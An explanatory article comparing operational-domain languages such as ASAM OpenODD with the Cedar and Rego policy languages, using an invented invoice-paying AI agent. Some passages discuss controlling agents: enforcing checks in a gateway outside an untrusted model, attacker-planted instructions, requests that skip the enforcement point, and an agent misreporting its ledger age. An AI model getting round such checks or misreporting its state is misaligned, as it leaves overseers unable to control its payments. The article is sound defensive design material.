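# Operating domain languages such as ASAM OpenODD compared with policy languages for AI agent permissions

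## What does an operating domain describe, and what does a permission policy decide?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, weather and time of day. ASAM OpenODD is a format for describing ODDs. A policy language is a formal language for writing permission rules, which a program applies to a request to decide whether to allow or refuse it. Examples include Cedar and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. Policy languages were developed for software security, and some companies now use them to control AI agents. An agent that can spend money or change records probably needs both kinds of limit, which are easy to confuse because checking either one gives a yes or a no.

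### Conditions a system was designed for

The standard definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

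An operational design domain (ODD) describes the system. ASAM, the association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes behind OpenODD, complains that people also use the term for the world as it actually is. ASAM calls that the operational domain, and it usually differs from the ODD.

ASAM suggests that the ODD of a feature that drives a car on motorways might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. If it starts to rain during a drive, the current operational domain (COD) changes, but the ODD stays the same until engineers redesign the feature. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard on describing ODDs, defines the COD as the present operating conditions in the immediate vicinity of the driving system. The COD then includes rain, which the ODD excludes, so the car is outside its ODD even though it may still be driving perfectly well.

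ISO calls for objective ODD boundaries, stated as numbers or something equally checkable. If a system can handle light rain but nothing heavier, its ODD should specify rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour. Rainfall is an attribute, a named property with a value that a rule can test. The standard's taxonomy is its hierarchical list of such attributes. A boundary may include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. One attribute may also depend on another. For example, ISO describes a vehicle with a top speed of 70 km/h when there is no rain and 40 km/h when there is.

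Each ODD belongs to one feature, and a vehicle can have several features. ASAM insists that a motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD covering both, not two. It would be useful to treat AI systems the same way, with one operating domain for each job. If a program pays invoices and answers suppliers' emails, stale accounting data matters a great deal for the first job and perhaps hardly at all for the second.

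The vocabulary is less settled than this suggests. ISO defines an operational domain as any set of operating conditions, including synthetic ones created for a test, and calls the place where a vehicle will be deployed the target operational domain. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) argues that the lack of a clear definition has led to many unnecessary terms. Shakeri also points out that the published "ODD taxonomies" are really taxonomies of the operational domain, since an ODD is specific to one system. ASAM's sense of the term, the real world as opposed to the design, is the easiest to remember, but Shakeri's is the one you can use in calculations.

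It works like this. Every attribute has a set of values it can take. Let road type be motorway, regional or rural, and let the presence of pedestrians be true or false. The operational domain is then the set of all combinations, which makes six pairs. A specification of the ODD is a list of statements joined by "and", each of which compares one attribute with a value: road type equals motorway, and pedestrians equals false. Only one of the six pairs satisfies both, so the ODD is a subset with a single member. The COD is also a pair, the one that the car's sensors measure at this time and place. To monitor the ODD is to evaluate the specification on that pair:

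COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri adds a third attribute, an operating speed below 60 km/h. Because speed is a real number, the set of situations becomes infinite, though the specification is still only three short statements. Speed is also a property of the car itself, and the car can change it. An ODD therefore mostly describes the car's surroundings but can also cover what the car does, which will matter for limits on what an agent does.

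### Requests and permissions

An access control mechanism allows or denies requests from people or programs to perform operations on resources. The older method bases the decision on the requester's identity, or on a role or group that an administrator has assigned to them. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, describes a more general method. The mechanism evaluates rules against attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation, and sometimes the environment. The guide's example rule lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. Because the rule doesn't name individual nurses or records, an administrator can update one attribute when a nurse moves to another department, which changes the nurse's access without changing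 the rule.

A recent specification splits a request into the same sort of parts. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define four:

- the subject, which is the user or machine on whose behalf the question arises
- the action, which may carry details of its own (to extend a library loan, by two weeks)
- the resource, which is the target of the action (the book)
- the context, which is the environment of the request, such as the time of day or the location it came from

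The first three are required and the context is optional. The answer is a decision, either true or false. The answer can also include extra information, such as a reason for a refusal or an instruction to log in with stronger credentials.

The decision point evaluates the policy and returns the answer. The enforcement point sits in the path of the request, queries the decision point, and then passes the request on or blocks it. The decision point can't block requests itself, so if a request can reach its target without going through an enforcement point, the policy won't stop it, however good the policy is. The API that Gazitt and colleagues specify is meant to let the two components come from different vendors.

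AI agents fit this arrangement quite well. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling software tools. The model itself only produces output, so to affect the world it needs a tool call, a structured request to run one function with given arguments. For example, one field might hold the function name, "pay invoice", and others the supplier, amount, currency and invoice number. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs the function.

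AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for enforcing policy outside the model, in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS treats the model as an untrusted party because its output is unpredictable and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. The gateway checks each call, including its arguments, against the policy. AWS sells this gateway, so it has an interest in promoting the design, but its reasoning about where to put the check doesn't depend on the product. By AWS's own description, the gateway enforces policy only on tool traffic that passes through it.

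### An agent that pays invoices

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that reads incoming invoices, compares them with the accounting ledger and pays them. The agent works under five rules.

1. A single payment may be at most 500 euros.
2. Payments in any 24 hours may add up to at most 2,000 euros.
3. Payments may go only to approved suppliers.
4. The ledger data that the agent relies on must be no older than 15 minutes.
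5. The agent makes no payments while a security incident is open.

Together the rules make up the agent's operating envelope, the declared limits on both its actions and the conditions around it.

Suppose the agent's connection to the accounting system fails at six in the morning, and at nine somebody in the office pays a 300-euro invoice from an approved supplier by hand. At ten the agent, whose copy of the ledger is now four hours old, requests payment of the same invoice. The decision point has only rules 1 and 3, so it allows the payment, and the supplier is paid twice. The payment was within the agent's permissions, but the situation was unsuitable for it.

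In the afternoon the connection is back, the ledger data is two minutes old and no incident is open. The agent requests a payment of 800 euros to the same supplier. This is exactly the situation the company set the agent up for, but the decision point refuses the payment because it is over 500 euros. A minute later, it would allow a payment within that limit.

The central difference is that a domain definition classifies situations as inside or outside what the system was designed for, while a policy authorizes or refuses a single request. Mathematically, both are functions that return true or false, but a domain definition takes a situation as input, and a policy takes a subject, an action, a resource and a context.

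One test for a rule is whether you could check it with no request pending. Rules 4 and 5 pass because you can always check whether the ledger is stale or an incident is open, and the answer is the same for every payment the agent might make. These are operating conditions, like rain on the motorway, and the ledger gets staler without anyone doing anything. Rules 1 and 3 are permissions, because there is no amount or supplier to check until a call arrives.

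Rule 2 is awkward because it depends on both the request and the running total of earlier payments. If the agent has paid out 1,600 euros since yesterday afternoon, a call for 450 euros would break the rule by bringing the total to 2,050, but a call for 350 euros would comply. Unlike rain, which the car doesn't cause, the total results from the agent's own earlier conduct. The closest equivalent in an ODD is probably the vehicle's speed, which the system also controls, but speed is a current reading, while the total is a sum over a day. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems are stateless. These systems keep no memory between requests and rely on the enforcement point to send every attribute the policy needs, so something outside them has to keep the running total.

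### Could one policy hold all five rules?

It could, more or less, because the company can send the ledger's age and the incident status as context with every payment request. Hu and colleagues allow for environment conditions, and one of AWS's sample policies refuses refunds more than 90 days after an order by comparing the order date with the current time. This may be all the company needs to block bad payments.

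It would still lose a few things that the driving engineers get from a separate definition. One is timing, because a policy is checked only when a request arrives. Shakeri describes ODD monitoring as continuous, and ISO wants it to forecast an approaching exit early enough for the system to react. If the ledger goes stale while the agent is halfway through deciding which of forty invoices to pay, a check at the moment of payment will block the payment, but the agent will already have reasoned from old data.

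A second loss is in testing. ISO has engineers use the ODD to sort test scenarios into those inside, outside and at the boundary, and to check that the system behaves properly in each. Engineers could do the same with a permission policy, but they would first have to separate the operating conditions from the rules about suppliers and amounts, which is extra work and easy to get wrong.

A denied permission and an exit from an ODD also have different consequences. When a decision point returns false, the request must not go forward. ISO's twin edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), notes that a driving system may operate outside its ODD for a while as it performs the fallback, the response that hands the car back to a person or brings it to a safe stop. This is necessary because a car that simply stopped acting when the rain started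 would be a hazard. The equivalent fallback for an agent with a half-finished batch of payments is a separate design question. An ODD does work like a permission in one respect, since ISO expects tests to confirm that the system rejects an attempt to switch it on outside its ODD.

The two kinds of rule also differ in where their values can safely come from. AWS distinguishes a customer's tier, which arrives in an identity token that the model can't alter, from an order quantity, which the model writes into the tool call. The model can safely supply the values for rules 1 and 3 because the gateway checks the same values that the tool uses. If the model writes 300 euros, the gateway checks 300 euros and the tool pays 300 euros. Under rule 4, however, an agent could wrongly report that its ledger is five minutes old, and making the payment wouldn't correct the error. The ledger's age therefore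 has to come from the accounting system or another source outside the model, much as a car needs a sensor to detect rain.

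## How does ASAM OpenODD write down an operating domain?

An OpenODD definition consists of rules over a taxonomy. The taxonomy supplies the attributes, such as road type and rainfall, and the rules mark values of those attributes as inside or outside the ODD. ASAM took most of the attributes from older standards. It was harder to work out the rules and to decide how to treat an attribute that no rule mentions.

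### From a list of attributes to a file format

According to ASAM, engineers used to write ODDs in ordinary prose, mostly for road tests. But a simulator can't determine from a phrase like "fair weather" whether a test with light drizzle is inside the ODD.

The first step was to agree on the attributes that describe an operating domain. *PAS 1883*, published in 2020 by BSI, the British standards body, was an early attempt. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document BSI can produce quickly to meet an immediate industry need, but it doesn't have the status of a British Standard. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) then specified an international taxonomy and requirements for the format of a definition.

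ISO (2022), a draft sent out for a vote, divides the attributes into three classes. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and lighting, and dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because its location is fixed, even though its state changes. Connectivity counts as an environmental condition, alongside wind and rain. It is probably the closest thing in the road taxonomy to the invoice agent's broken link to the accounting system. Users may add their own attributes if they put them at the right place in the hierarchy, justify them and avoid conflicts with the existing ones.

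ASAM describes the ISO 34503 format as structured natural language for people, and OpenODD as a format that people can read but that is mainly for computers. In slides for the German Aerospace Center, Shakeri (2024) says the OpenODD project doesn't aim to develop another taxonomy.

ASAM began work on OpenODD with a concept paper, which it dates to November 2021. ASAM (2022) announced the concept in a press release on 1 February 2022, giving the example of a city that publishes an ODD for its centre so that carmakers can compare their vehicles with it. The project to turn the concept into a standard held its kick-off meeting on 3 and 4 August 2022. The project planned the public review for January 2024, but ASAM was still inviting comments in February 2025. ASAM released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and still listed it as the current version in April 2026.

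### What the engineers asked for

The concept paper is best read as a record of what engineers wanted, not as the standard itself, because its working group accepted every relevant proposal and left the later project to choose between them. The group imagined eight kinds of user. For instance, a development engineer needs clear criteria for detecting that a car is leaving its ODD, and a road network operator wants to warn vehicles whose planned route is likely to take them outside theirs.

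ASAM sorted the resulting requirements into clusters (fifteen in the paper's table, thirteen in its text). Some cover conveniences, such as parameters that users can fill in later and compatibility with ASAM's other formats. Others determine what kind of language OpenODD can be.

One of these is the binary boundary, which means the language has to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD. A vague term like "heavy rain" therefore needs a definition. In one example, ASAM defines it as more than 5 mm per hour with droplets larger than 1 mm. In the paper's list of parameters, which follows an American lexicon here, heavy rain starts above 7.6 mm per hour. A shower of 6 mm per hour could therefore be outside one ODD and inside another, even if both exclude heavy rain. ASAM has good reason, then, to require every ODD to refer to the taxonomy it uses.

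Conditional statements express dependencies between attributes, such as a lower top speed in the rain. A limit can also call a function defined outside the ODD. In one of ASAM's examples, the vehicle must stay below 95% of the speed limit, which separate software looks up.

Composability, the ability to combine ODDs, requires keeping track of which limits belong together. In ASAM's example, one ODD covers highways with traffic at up to 130 km/h, only in sunshine, and another covers urban roads with traffic at up to 50 km/h, in sunshine or rain. Merging them attribute by attribute would allow both road types, traffic at up to 130 km/h, and sunshine or rain, so the merged ODD would include 130 km/h traffic on urban roads in the rain. ASAM's combined ODD avoids this by applying each limit only to its own road type.

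The same mistake is easy to make with an agent that is allowed to use day-old ledger data for emails but not for payments. Carelessly merging the definitions for the two tasks would let the agent pay invoices based on day-old data.

### No motorways in the rain

The group carried two trial syntaxes through the concept paper. The first borrows from OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a programming language for describing test scenarios, in which the word `keep` introduces a constraint that must hold. ASAM uses it to write the rule that a driving feature may not use motorways in the rain:

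```
keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)
```

The sign `!=` means "is not equal to" and the arrow means "implies", so the constraint is that if there is any rain, the road isn't a motorway. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so only a motorway in the rain breaks the constraint. A city road in the rain satisfies it, as does any road on a dry day. Elsewhere in the paper, ASAM gives the logically equivalent rule that being on a motorway implies no rain.

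The second syntax looks more like English:

```
SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain
```

ASAM explains the meaning of such statements by analogy with a query in SQL, the usual database language. The query runs on an imaginary table with one row for every possible situation and one column for every attribute, and it returns the rows that satisfy the condition after the word WHERE. The ODD specification corresponds to that condition, and the returned rows are the ODD.

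Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) describes MUSICC, a British catalogue of test scenarios in which users could already write a basic ODD as a search query. The Catapult concluded that this simple approach wouldn't support all likely uses, and called on the community to develop a more sophisticated language.

The two syntaxes aren't quite interchangeable. The `keep` line only forbids something. The SUITABLE line allows dry motorways but doesn't cover city roads, so whether those are allowed depends on a default.

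A few more keywords complete the second syntax. MEASURE gives an attribute its type and unit, DETERMINE defines a named condition, and ADDCOND adds something new to the taxonomy. With these, the company that runs the invoice agent could write its two operating conditions, a fresh ledger and no open security incident, roughly as follows:

```
MEASURE ledger_age TYPE numeric UNITS min
DETERMINE ledger_stale WHEN ledger_age > 15
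UNSUITABLE * WHEN ledger_stale OR incident_open
```

The star stands for everything. For this to work, the company would first have to write a taxonomy that includes ledgers and incidents, because the driving taxonomies don't.

The English keywords are supposed to help people who don't program, but they don't prevent errors. ASAM gives an example of a feature that drives at up to 80 km/h, or up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The `keep` version of the fog limit is correct. The other version correctly marks speeds above 40 km/h as unsuitable in heavy fog, but its next line marks low speeds as suitable *except* in heavy fog. Taken literally, this excludes slow driving in heavy fog, which the rule was supposed to allow. It's probably a slip in a draft, but a reviewer could easily miss it because each line sounds reasonable by itself.

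### What version 1.0.0 standardizes

The published standard defines the content of an ODD separately from the way a file presents it, using a data model that doesn't depend on any particular technology. The model is in UML, a notation for drawing the kinds of object in a system and the relations between them. The model covers how taxonomies and related concepts fit together, with modular rules that include or exclude particular conditions. It also covers the COD, so a record of the car's sensor readings can use the same structure as the ODD.

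ASAM then maps the model to several formats, including YAML, tables such as spreadsheets, and OpenSCENARIO DSL, a scenario language related to the first trial syntax. YAML is a plain-text format that shows structure by indentation, and programmers often use it for settings. ASAM intends software to translate an ODD from one format to another, so a regulator could review a spreadsheet while a simulator loads the same definition in YAML. ASAM also provides for translation between human languages, so that a German and a Japanese engineer can interpret the same ODD in the same way.

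ASAM's summary of the standard doesn't list the SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE keywords among the formats. Inclusion and exclusion rules seem to have replaced them. The requirement clusters and both trial syntaxes come only from the concept paper, so readers can't assume that version 1.0.0 includes their details.

For an agent's operating envelope, the separation may be more useful than any of the formats. A finance department could keep the limits in a table that accountants understand, and the agent's monitoring software could load the same limits from a text file. Without a common model, the company would have to maintain two copies, which might not agree.

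### A parking space in the snow

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025), a paper about a tool that translates ODDs into formal logic, includes a worked example in YAML. The tool's input language draws on internal documents from carmakers and approximates the YAML format of OpenODD 1.0.0. The paper lists full alignment with the standard as future work, so the example gives a fair idea of the style, but its details may differ from the standard's.

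The ODD is for a parking assistant, and it has three named modules. A module is a group of conditions that comes out true or false as a whole. The first lists the conditions the assistant supports:

```
supported_parking_lot_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    parking_lot_length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true
```

INCLUDE_AND means that every condition below it must hold. The parking space must be longer than 12 m (exactly 12 m isn't enough), and it must lie on a curve. The second condition is odd because it excludes straight spaces. Perhaps the engineers meant that the assistant can also handle curves.

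The second module describes the conditions that the assistant can't handle:

```
unsupported_parking_lot_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface:
      - puddle
      - snow_covered
    location:
      - on_shoulder
      - partly_on_subject_vehicle_lane
```

The dashes mark alternatives, so the surface condition holds if there is a puddle or snow, and the location condition holds if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. INCLUDE_AND joins the two conditions, so the module is true only when both hold. The keyword INCLUDE_AND is a little misleading because the module describes situations that the ODD will leave out.

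The third module combines the other two:

```
parking_lot_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - supported_parking_lot_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - unsupported_parking_lot_conditions
```

EXCLUDE_OR rules a situation out if any module in the list below it is true. There is only one in the list, so the word "or" makes no difference yet. It would if the engineers added a second excluded module, say for darkness. In logical notation, the whole ODD comes to:

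inside = supported AND NOT unsupported

The COD in the example, which you can check by hand, is a snow-covered space 13 m long on the shoulder of a curve.

| Module | Condition | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | longer than 12 m | 13 m | true |
| Supported | on a curve | yes | true |
| Unsupported | puddle or snow | snow | true |
| Unsupported | on the shoulder or partly in the lane | on the shoulder | true |

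The first and second modules are true because both conditions in each are true. The third is then "true and not true", which is false, so the parking space is outside the ODD. Rafie and colleagues got the same answer from a solver, a program that works on logical formulas.

If the snow melts and leaves a dry surface, the second module becomes false and the space is inside the ODD. The same happens if the snow stays but the space is neither on the shoulder nor in the vehicle's lane. Snow alone therefore does not put a space outside this ODD, though someone skimming the list of unsupported conditions might assume it does.

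A monitor that checked the wrong module would also give a wrong answer. The snowy space on the shoulder satisfies the first module, which covers the supported conditions, so a monitor that tested only that module would let the assistant start. The names help people review the file, but engineers still have to make sure the monitor evaluates the top-level module.

The invoice agent's operating conditions fit the same pattern. This version is invented:

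```
current_ledger:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    ledger_age: <= 15 min
open_incident:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    incident_status: open
payment_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - current_ledger
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - open_incident
```

At ten in the morning, the agent's copy of the ledger is four hours old, so the first module is false and the agent is outside its domain whether or not there is an incident. In the afternoon, the copy is two minutes old and there is no incident, so the agent is inside its domain.

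### Attributes that nobody mentioned

The parking ODD contains no condition about darkness, so whether the assistant may park at night depends on how the format treats omitted conditions. ASAM's concept paper offers two modes. In restrictive mode, anything in the taxonomy that the ODD doesn't mention is outside the operating domain, while in permissive mode it is inside. Software engineers call these approaches "deny by default" and "allow by default".

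The difference is clearest with an ODD that contains only the SUITABLE line about motorways. Suppose the taxonomy has just two road types and two kinds of weather.

| Situation | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, dry | inside | inside |
| Motorway, rain | outside | outside |
| City road, dry | outside | inside |
| City road, rain | outside | inside |

An ODD with no statements excludes everything in restrictive mode and includes everything in permissive mode, so every ODD must specify a global mode. ASAM's concept otherwise requires only a reference to a taxonomy.

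ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the global setting, citing an argument from Connected Places Catapult. The real world contains conditions that no taxonomy includes. Engineers are unlikely to have designed a driving system specifically for a condition they didn't foresee, so by the standard definition it belongs outside the ODD. A restrictive definition excludes such conditions instead of leaving their status unclear, as a permissive one does.

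Updates to the taxonomy strengthen the argument. ASAM gives the example of a taxonomy that lists low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, and later adds cloudbursts. A restrictive ODD that allows low and medium rainfall excludes cloudbursts before and after the update. A permissive ODD that doesn't mention cloudbursts starts to include them after the update, even though its engineers haven't edited the file or tested the car in a cloudburst.

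An agent's taxonomy would probably change faster than a list of weather conditions. If the company added an attribute for whether the accounting system is being migrated, a permissive definition would let the agent keep paying invoices during a migration until somebody remembered to forbid it. A restrictive definition would make the agent stop until somebody had considered whether to allow it, which could be annoying but is safer.

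ASAM suggests permissive mode for wide ODDs, where a list of everything the system can handle would be very long. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a proposal for farm machinery that draws on the concept paper, notes that engineers can set the mode globally or for individual attributes. For example, an ODD could be permissive about types of road sign and restrictive about weather.

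Neither mode works well for numerical attributes, so ASAM recommends giving them an explicit range in both. A blank permissive ODD, for example, would accept any lane width in the taxonomy, but ASAM doubts that a normal-sized automated vehicle could handle a lane 1.5 m wide. Similarly, a permissive definition for the invoice agent would accept data from last year if it set no limit on ledger age.

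The taxonomy's hierarchy also affects how attributes the author doesn't mention are treated. ISO requires that including a general attribute also include all its predefined sub-attributes. An author who includes "rainfall" in a restrictive ODD has therefore included heavy rain, and has to be more specific to keep it out. Exclusion works the same way in ASAM's concept, where a ban on junctions covers every type of junction.

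Even in restrictive mode, a monitor can evaluate the ODD only on the attributes it receives. If the parking assistant's sensors report length, curve, surface and location, an oil spill that none of them registers will leave the result unchanged in either mode, even though the restrictive ODD excludes it. ASAM accepts that a taxonomy can never be exhaustive and asks only that each ODD be complete relative to its taxonomy, which a program can check.

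The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to misread. ASAM warns that lawyers would call "the court allows act X" permissive language. In an ODD, a statement that allows one thing belongs to restrictive mode, because everything else stays forbidden.

### Two other ways to write an ODD

*A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal language whose semantics is close to that of OpenODD's queries. A specification in this language determines, for every situation, whether it is inside the ODD. According to Rafie and colleagues, Irvine's group proposed a language that people could read, and Schwalb's group extended it with semantics based on SQL. The result closely resembles OpenODD's second trial syntax, probably because Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick co-wrote the academic work and led ASAM's concept group. This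 approach lets non-programmers read the specification while keeping it precise enough to classify each situation.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on preventing engineers from writing a faulty ODD. Pkl is a language that Apple developed for writing configuration files. An author can attach checks to each setting, and Pkl does not produce the file if a value fails them.

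Skoglund and colleagues turned the ISO 34503 taxonomy into a set of Pkl templates. A template declares which attributes exist, what values they may take and, where sensible, a default. Lane width, for example, must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. The direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand and has no default, so the engineer writing an ODD has to choose one. The engineer creates a specific ODD from the template by filling in the missing values and overriding defaults. The engineer can change existing properties but can't add new ones, which should also catch a misspelt name.

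In one test the template capped the speed limit at 30, and Skoglund and colleagues entered 31. Pkl stopped with an error message that showed the constraint, the invalid value and the template line. When all the checks pass, Pkl exports the ODD as YAML or JSON, another common text format for data. The researchers also turn the exported file into a tree diagram for reviewers.

The paper describes its ODDs as restrictive, because engineers must specify parameters explicitly. But if an engineer doesn't mention lane width, the template supplies a default of 2.7 m, so the attribute is neither wholly excluded nor wholly included. Whoever wrote the template therefore decides how omitted attributes are treated. The defaults save a lot of typing and work well if they are cautious. A reviewer should still read the exported file, because the lines the engineer typed may be only a small part of the ODD.

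A company with several agents might find templates useful. Its security team could write one that requires the maximum ledger age to be between 1 and 60 minutes and sets no default. Each department would then choose a limit for its own agent, and a typo that changed 15 minutes to 1,500 would be caught before it reached the agent.

The Pkl check covers only the definition, so it can confirm that 15 minutes is a permissible limit but not that the ledger is currently less than 15 minutes old. Skoglund and colleagues consider their support for tests and runtime checks partial, and they leave comparing one ODD with another and compatibility with OpenODD to future work.

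## How do Cedar and Open Policy Agent decide whether an agent may act?

An ODD file can specify that a stale ledger is outside the invoice agent's domain, but another program has to stop the payment. Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) are open-source engines that software can query before allowing an action. Cedar returns either allow or deny, and it resolves conflicts between policies in one fixed way. OPA can return almost any kind of result, and the person writing the rules has to decide how to resolve conflicts between them.

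### How Cedar reaches a decision

AWS developed Cedar purely for authorization. A Cedar request has the same four parts as an Authorization API request, but Cedar calls the subject the principal. The principal, action and resource are entities, which are named things, such as a user or a photo album, that can belong to groups. The context is a plain record of facts.

A Cedar policy begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in brackets and specifies the principals, actions and resources to which the policy applies. It must mention all three, but `principal` on its own means any principal. Conditions can come after the scope, and the policy then applies only if any `when` condition is true and any `unless` condition is false.

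The engine evaluates each policy separately. It fills in the values from the request and checks the scope. If the scope matches, it works through the conditions in order. Each policy evaluates to true, false or an error.

Cedar then combines the results. If any forbid policy is true, the decision is Deny. If no forbid policy is true and at least one permit policy is, the decision is Allow. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

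With no policies, Cedar therefore denies every request. This resembles the restrictive mode that ASAM recommends for ODDs, but Cedar has no permissive mode. To allow requests by default, an author has to write a permit policy with an unrestricted scope, which a reviewer can at least see.

In Cedar, a forbid policy overrides a permit policy, however specific the permit policy is. In an example from Cedar's documentation, one policy permits Jane to do anything with a photo called vacation.jpg. Another forbids everyone except a photo's owner from viewing photos tagged Private. The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin, so Jane can't view it, even though the permit policy names both her and the photo.

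The order of Cedar policies doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on whether any forbid policy and any permit policy evaluate to true. AWS says it has used automated reasoning to prove this, as well as that Cedar denies requests by default and that forbid policies override permit policies.

Forbid policies override permit policies, which is useful in a company where several teams write rules. If the security team forbids payments during an incident, the finance department can't cancel the ban by adding a permit policy later. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* points out that an exception inside a forbid policy doesn't grant anything. If a policy forbids payments unless a manager asks for them, the manager still needs a permit policy to make a payment.

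When a policy produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides using the others. Its designers considered refusing every request that triggers an error, but they worried that an application working correctly with 100 policies might start refusing everything because of a mistake in the 101st. However, Cedar also skips forbid policies that produce errors. If the policy against payments during an incident fails, say because the request lacks the incident status, a permit policy can still let the payment through. Cedar's response lists any errors, so the application can refuse the request itself, which would be a sensible precaution for an agent that spends money.

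A Cedar policy also can't run a loop, remember an earlier request or change anything in the outside world. AWS says that evaluation therefore always finishes, and that in common cases its running time grows only linearly, so the check doesn't delay the agent.

### Rules 3 and 5 in Cedar

Rule 3 of the invoice example limits payments to approved suppliers, and Rule 5 stops payments while a security incident is open. Here is an illustrative version in Cedar, with the supplier as the resource:

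```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource in SupplierList::"approved"
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when { context.incidentOpen };
```

The approved list is a group of entities, so the finance department can add a supplier without editing the policy. The application has to give Cedar the group's current members and the incident status.

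Suppose the agent requests a payment of 300 euros to Brandt, an approved supplier, and no incident is open. The permit policy is true because its scope matches the agent, the action and the supplier, and the policy has no conditions. The forbid policy's scope also matches, but its condition is false, so Cedar returns Allow. An hour later, an incident is open and the agent requests another payment to Brandt. Both policies are now true, so Cedar returns Deny.

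| Payment | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier, no incident | true | false | Allow |
| Approved supplier, incident open | true | true | Deny |
| Unapproved supplier, no incident | false | false | Deny |

The response also lists the policies that determined the decision. The list contains the forbid policy for the payment during the incident, and it is empty for the payment to the unapproved supplier because no policy matched. The company can therefore tell from its logs whether a payment was denied because a policy forbade it or because no policy permitted it.

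The company should add Rule 1, the limit of 500 euros per payment, as a condition on the existing permit policy, or forbid payments above 500 euros. If it added the limit as a second permit policy, a payment would have to satisfy only one of the two, because one true permit policy is enough for Cedar. The new policy would then allow a 300-euro payment to an unapproved supplier, and the old one would still allow an 800-euro payment to Brandt.

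A policy can also mishandle the exact limit. AWS gives a sample policy for a tool that issues refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Rule 1 allows exactly 500 euros, so a company that copied the sample would block legitimate invoices for that amount.

Cedar's documentation recommends identifiers that are never reused. If Brandt closes and a different firm takes the name, a policy that refers to suppliers by name would apply to the new firm as if it were the old one. The example uses names only for readability.

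### How Open Policy Agent reaches a decision

OPA's developers intended it for policies of every kind, including rate limits and rules about which servers a company trusts. OPA can run as a library inside another program or as a separate service beside it. Its language, Rego, is based on Datalog, a language for querying data by logical rules, but Rego also handles nested documents such as JSON files.

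A Rego rule can use data from several places. The program that requests a decision sends a document called `input`, which might contain the agent's tool call. Another document, `data`, holds information that OPA has already loaded into memory, such as the list of approved suppliers. A rule can also use the built-in function `http.send` to fetch information from another server during evaluation.

Each of these can go out of date in a different way. If OPA reloads the supplier list once an hour, the agent may be able to pay a supplier for most of an hour after the finance department has removed it. Looking up the supplier during evaluation avoids this delay, but the server that holds the list has to be running.

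A rule gives a name a value if all the expressions in the rule are true. If any expression fails, the name stays undefined, meaning it has no value, rather than becoming false. An author can supply a fallback with the keyword `default`. If several rules can each make `allow` true, satisfying any one of them is enough.

Rules can also use each other's results. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* calls these results "virtual documents" because the policy computes them and OPA doesn't load them from outside. Rules refer to them the same way they refer to loaded data. One team can write a rule that works out who has which role in the company, and another team can use the answer without knowing how the rule works.

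OPA's final answer can be true or false, but it can also be a number, text, a list or a whole document. For example, a program could query OPA for the suppliers the agent may pay today and get back a list.

Rego has no equivalent of Cedar's permit and forbid. `allow` and `deny` are just names that policy writers often choose, and OPA gives neither priority. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* gives an example in which power users get 32 GB of memory and restricted users get 4 GB. Bob is accidentally in both groups, so two rules give the same name different values, and OPA returns an error instead of choosing one.

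An author can avoid the error by chaining rules with the keyword `else`, which makes OPA stop at the first match. In another of OPA's examples, the first rule allows a superuser to do anything and the next denies access to administrative pages from outside the network. A superuser who requests an administrative page from outside matches both rules, and OPA allows the request because the superuser rule comes first. If the author swapped the rules, OPA would deny it. OPA's developers recommend using `else` sparingly.

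### Rules 3 and 5 in Rego

This illustrative version follows Cedar's logic, with refusal as the default and a ban that overrides permission:

```
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_invoice"
    input.supplier in data.approved_suppliers
    not blocked
}

blocked if input.incident_open
```

The first line names the package, which keeps these rules separate from others in the same engine. The supplier comes from the tool call, and the approved list comes from data OPA has already loaded. Software outside the model adds the incident status to the input.

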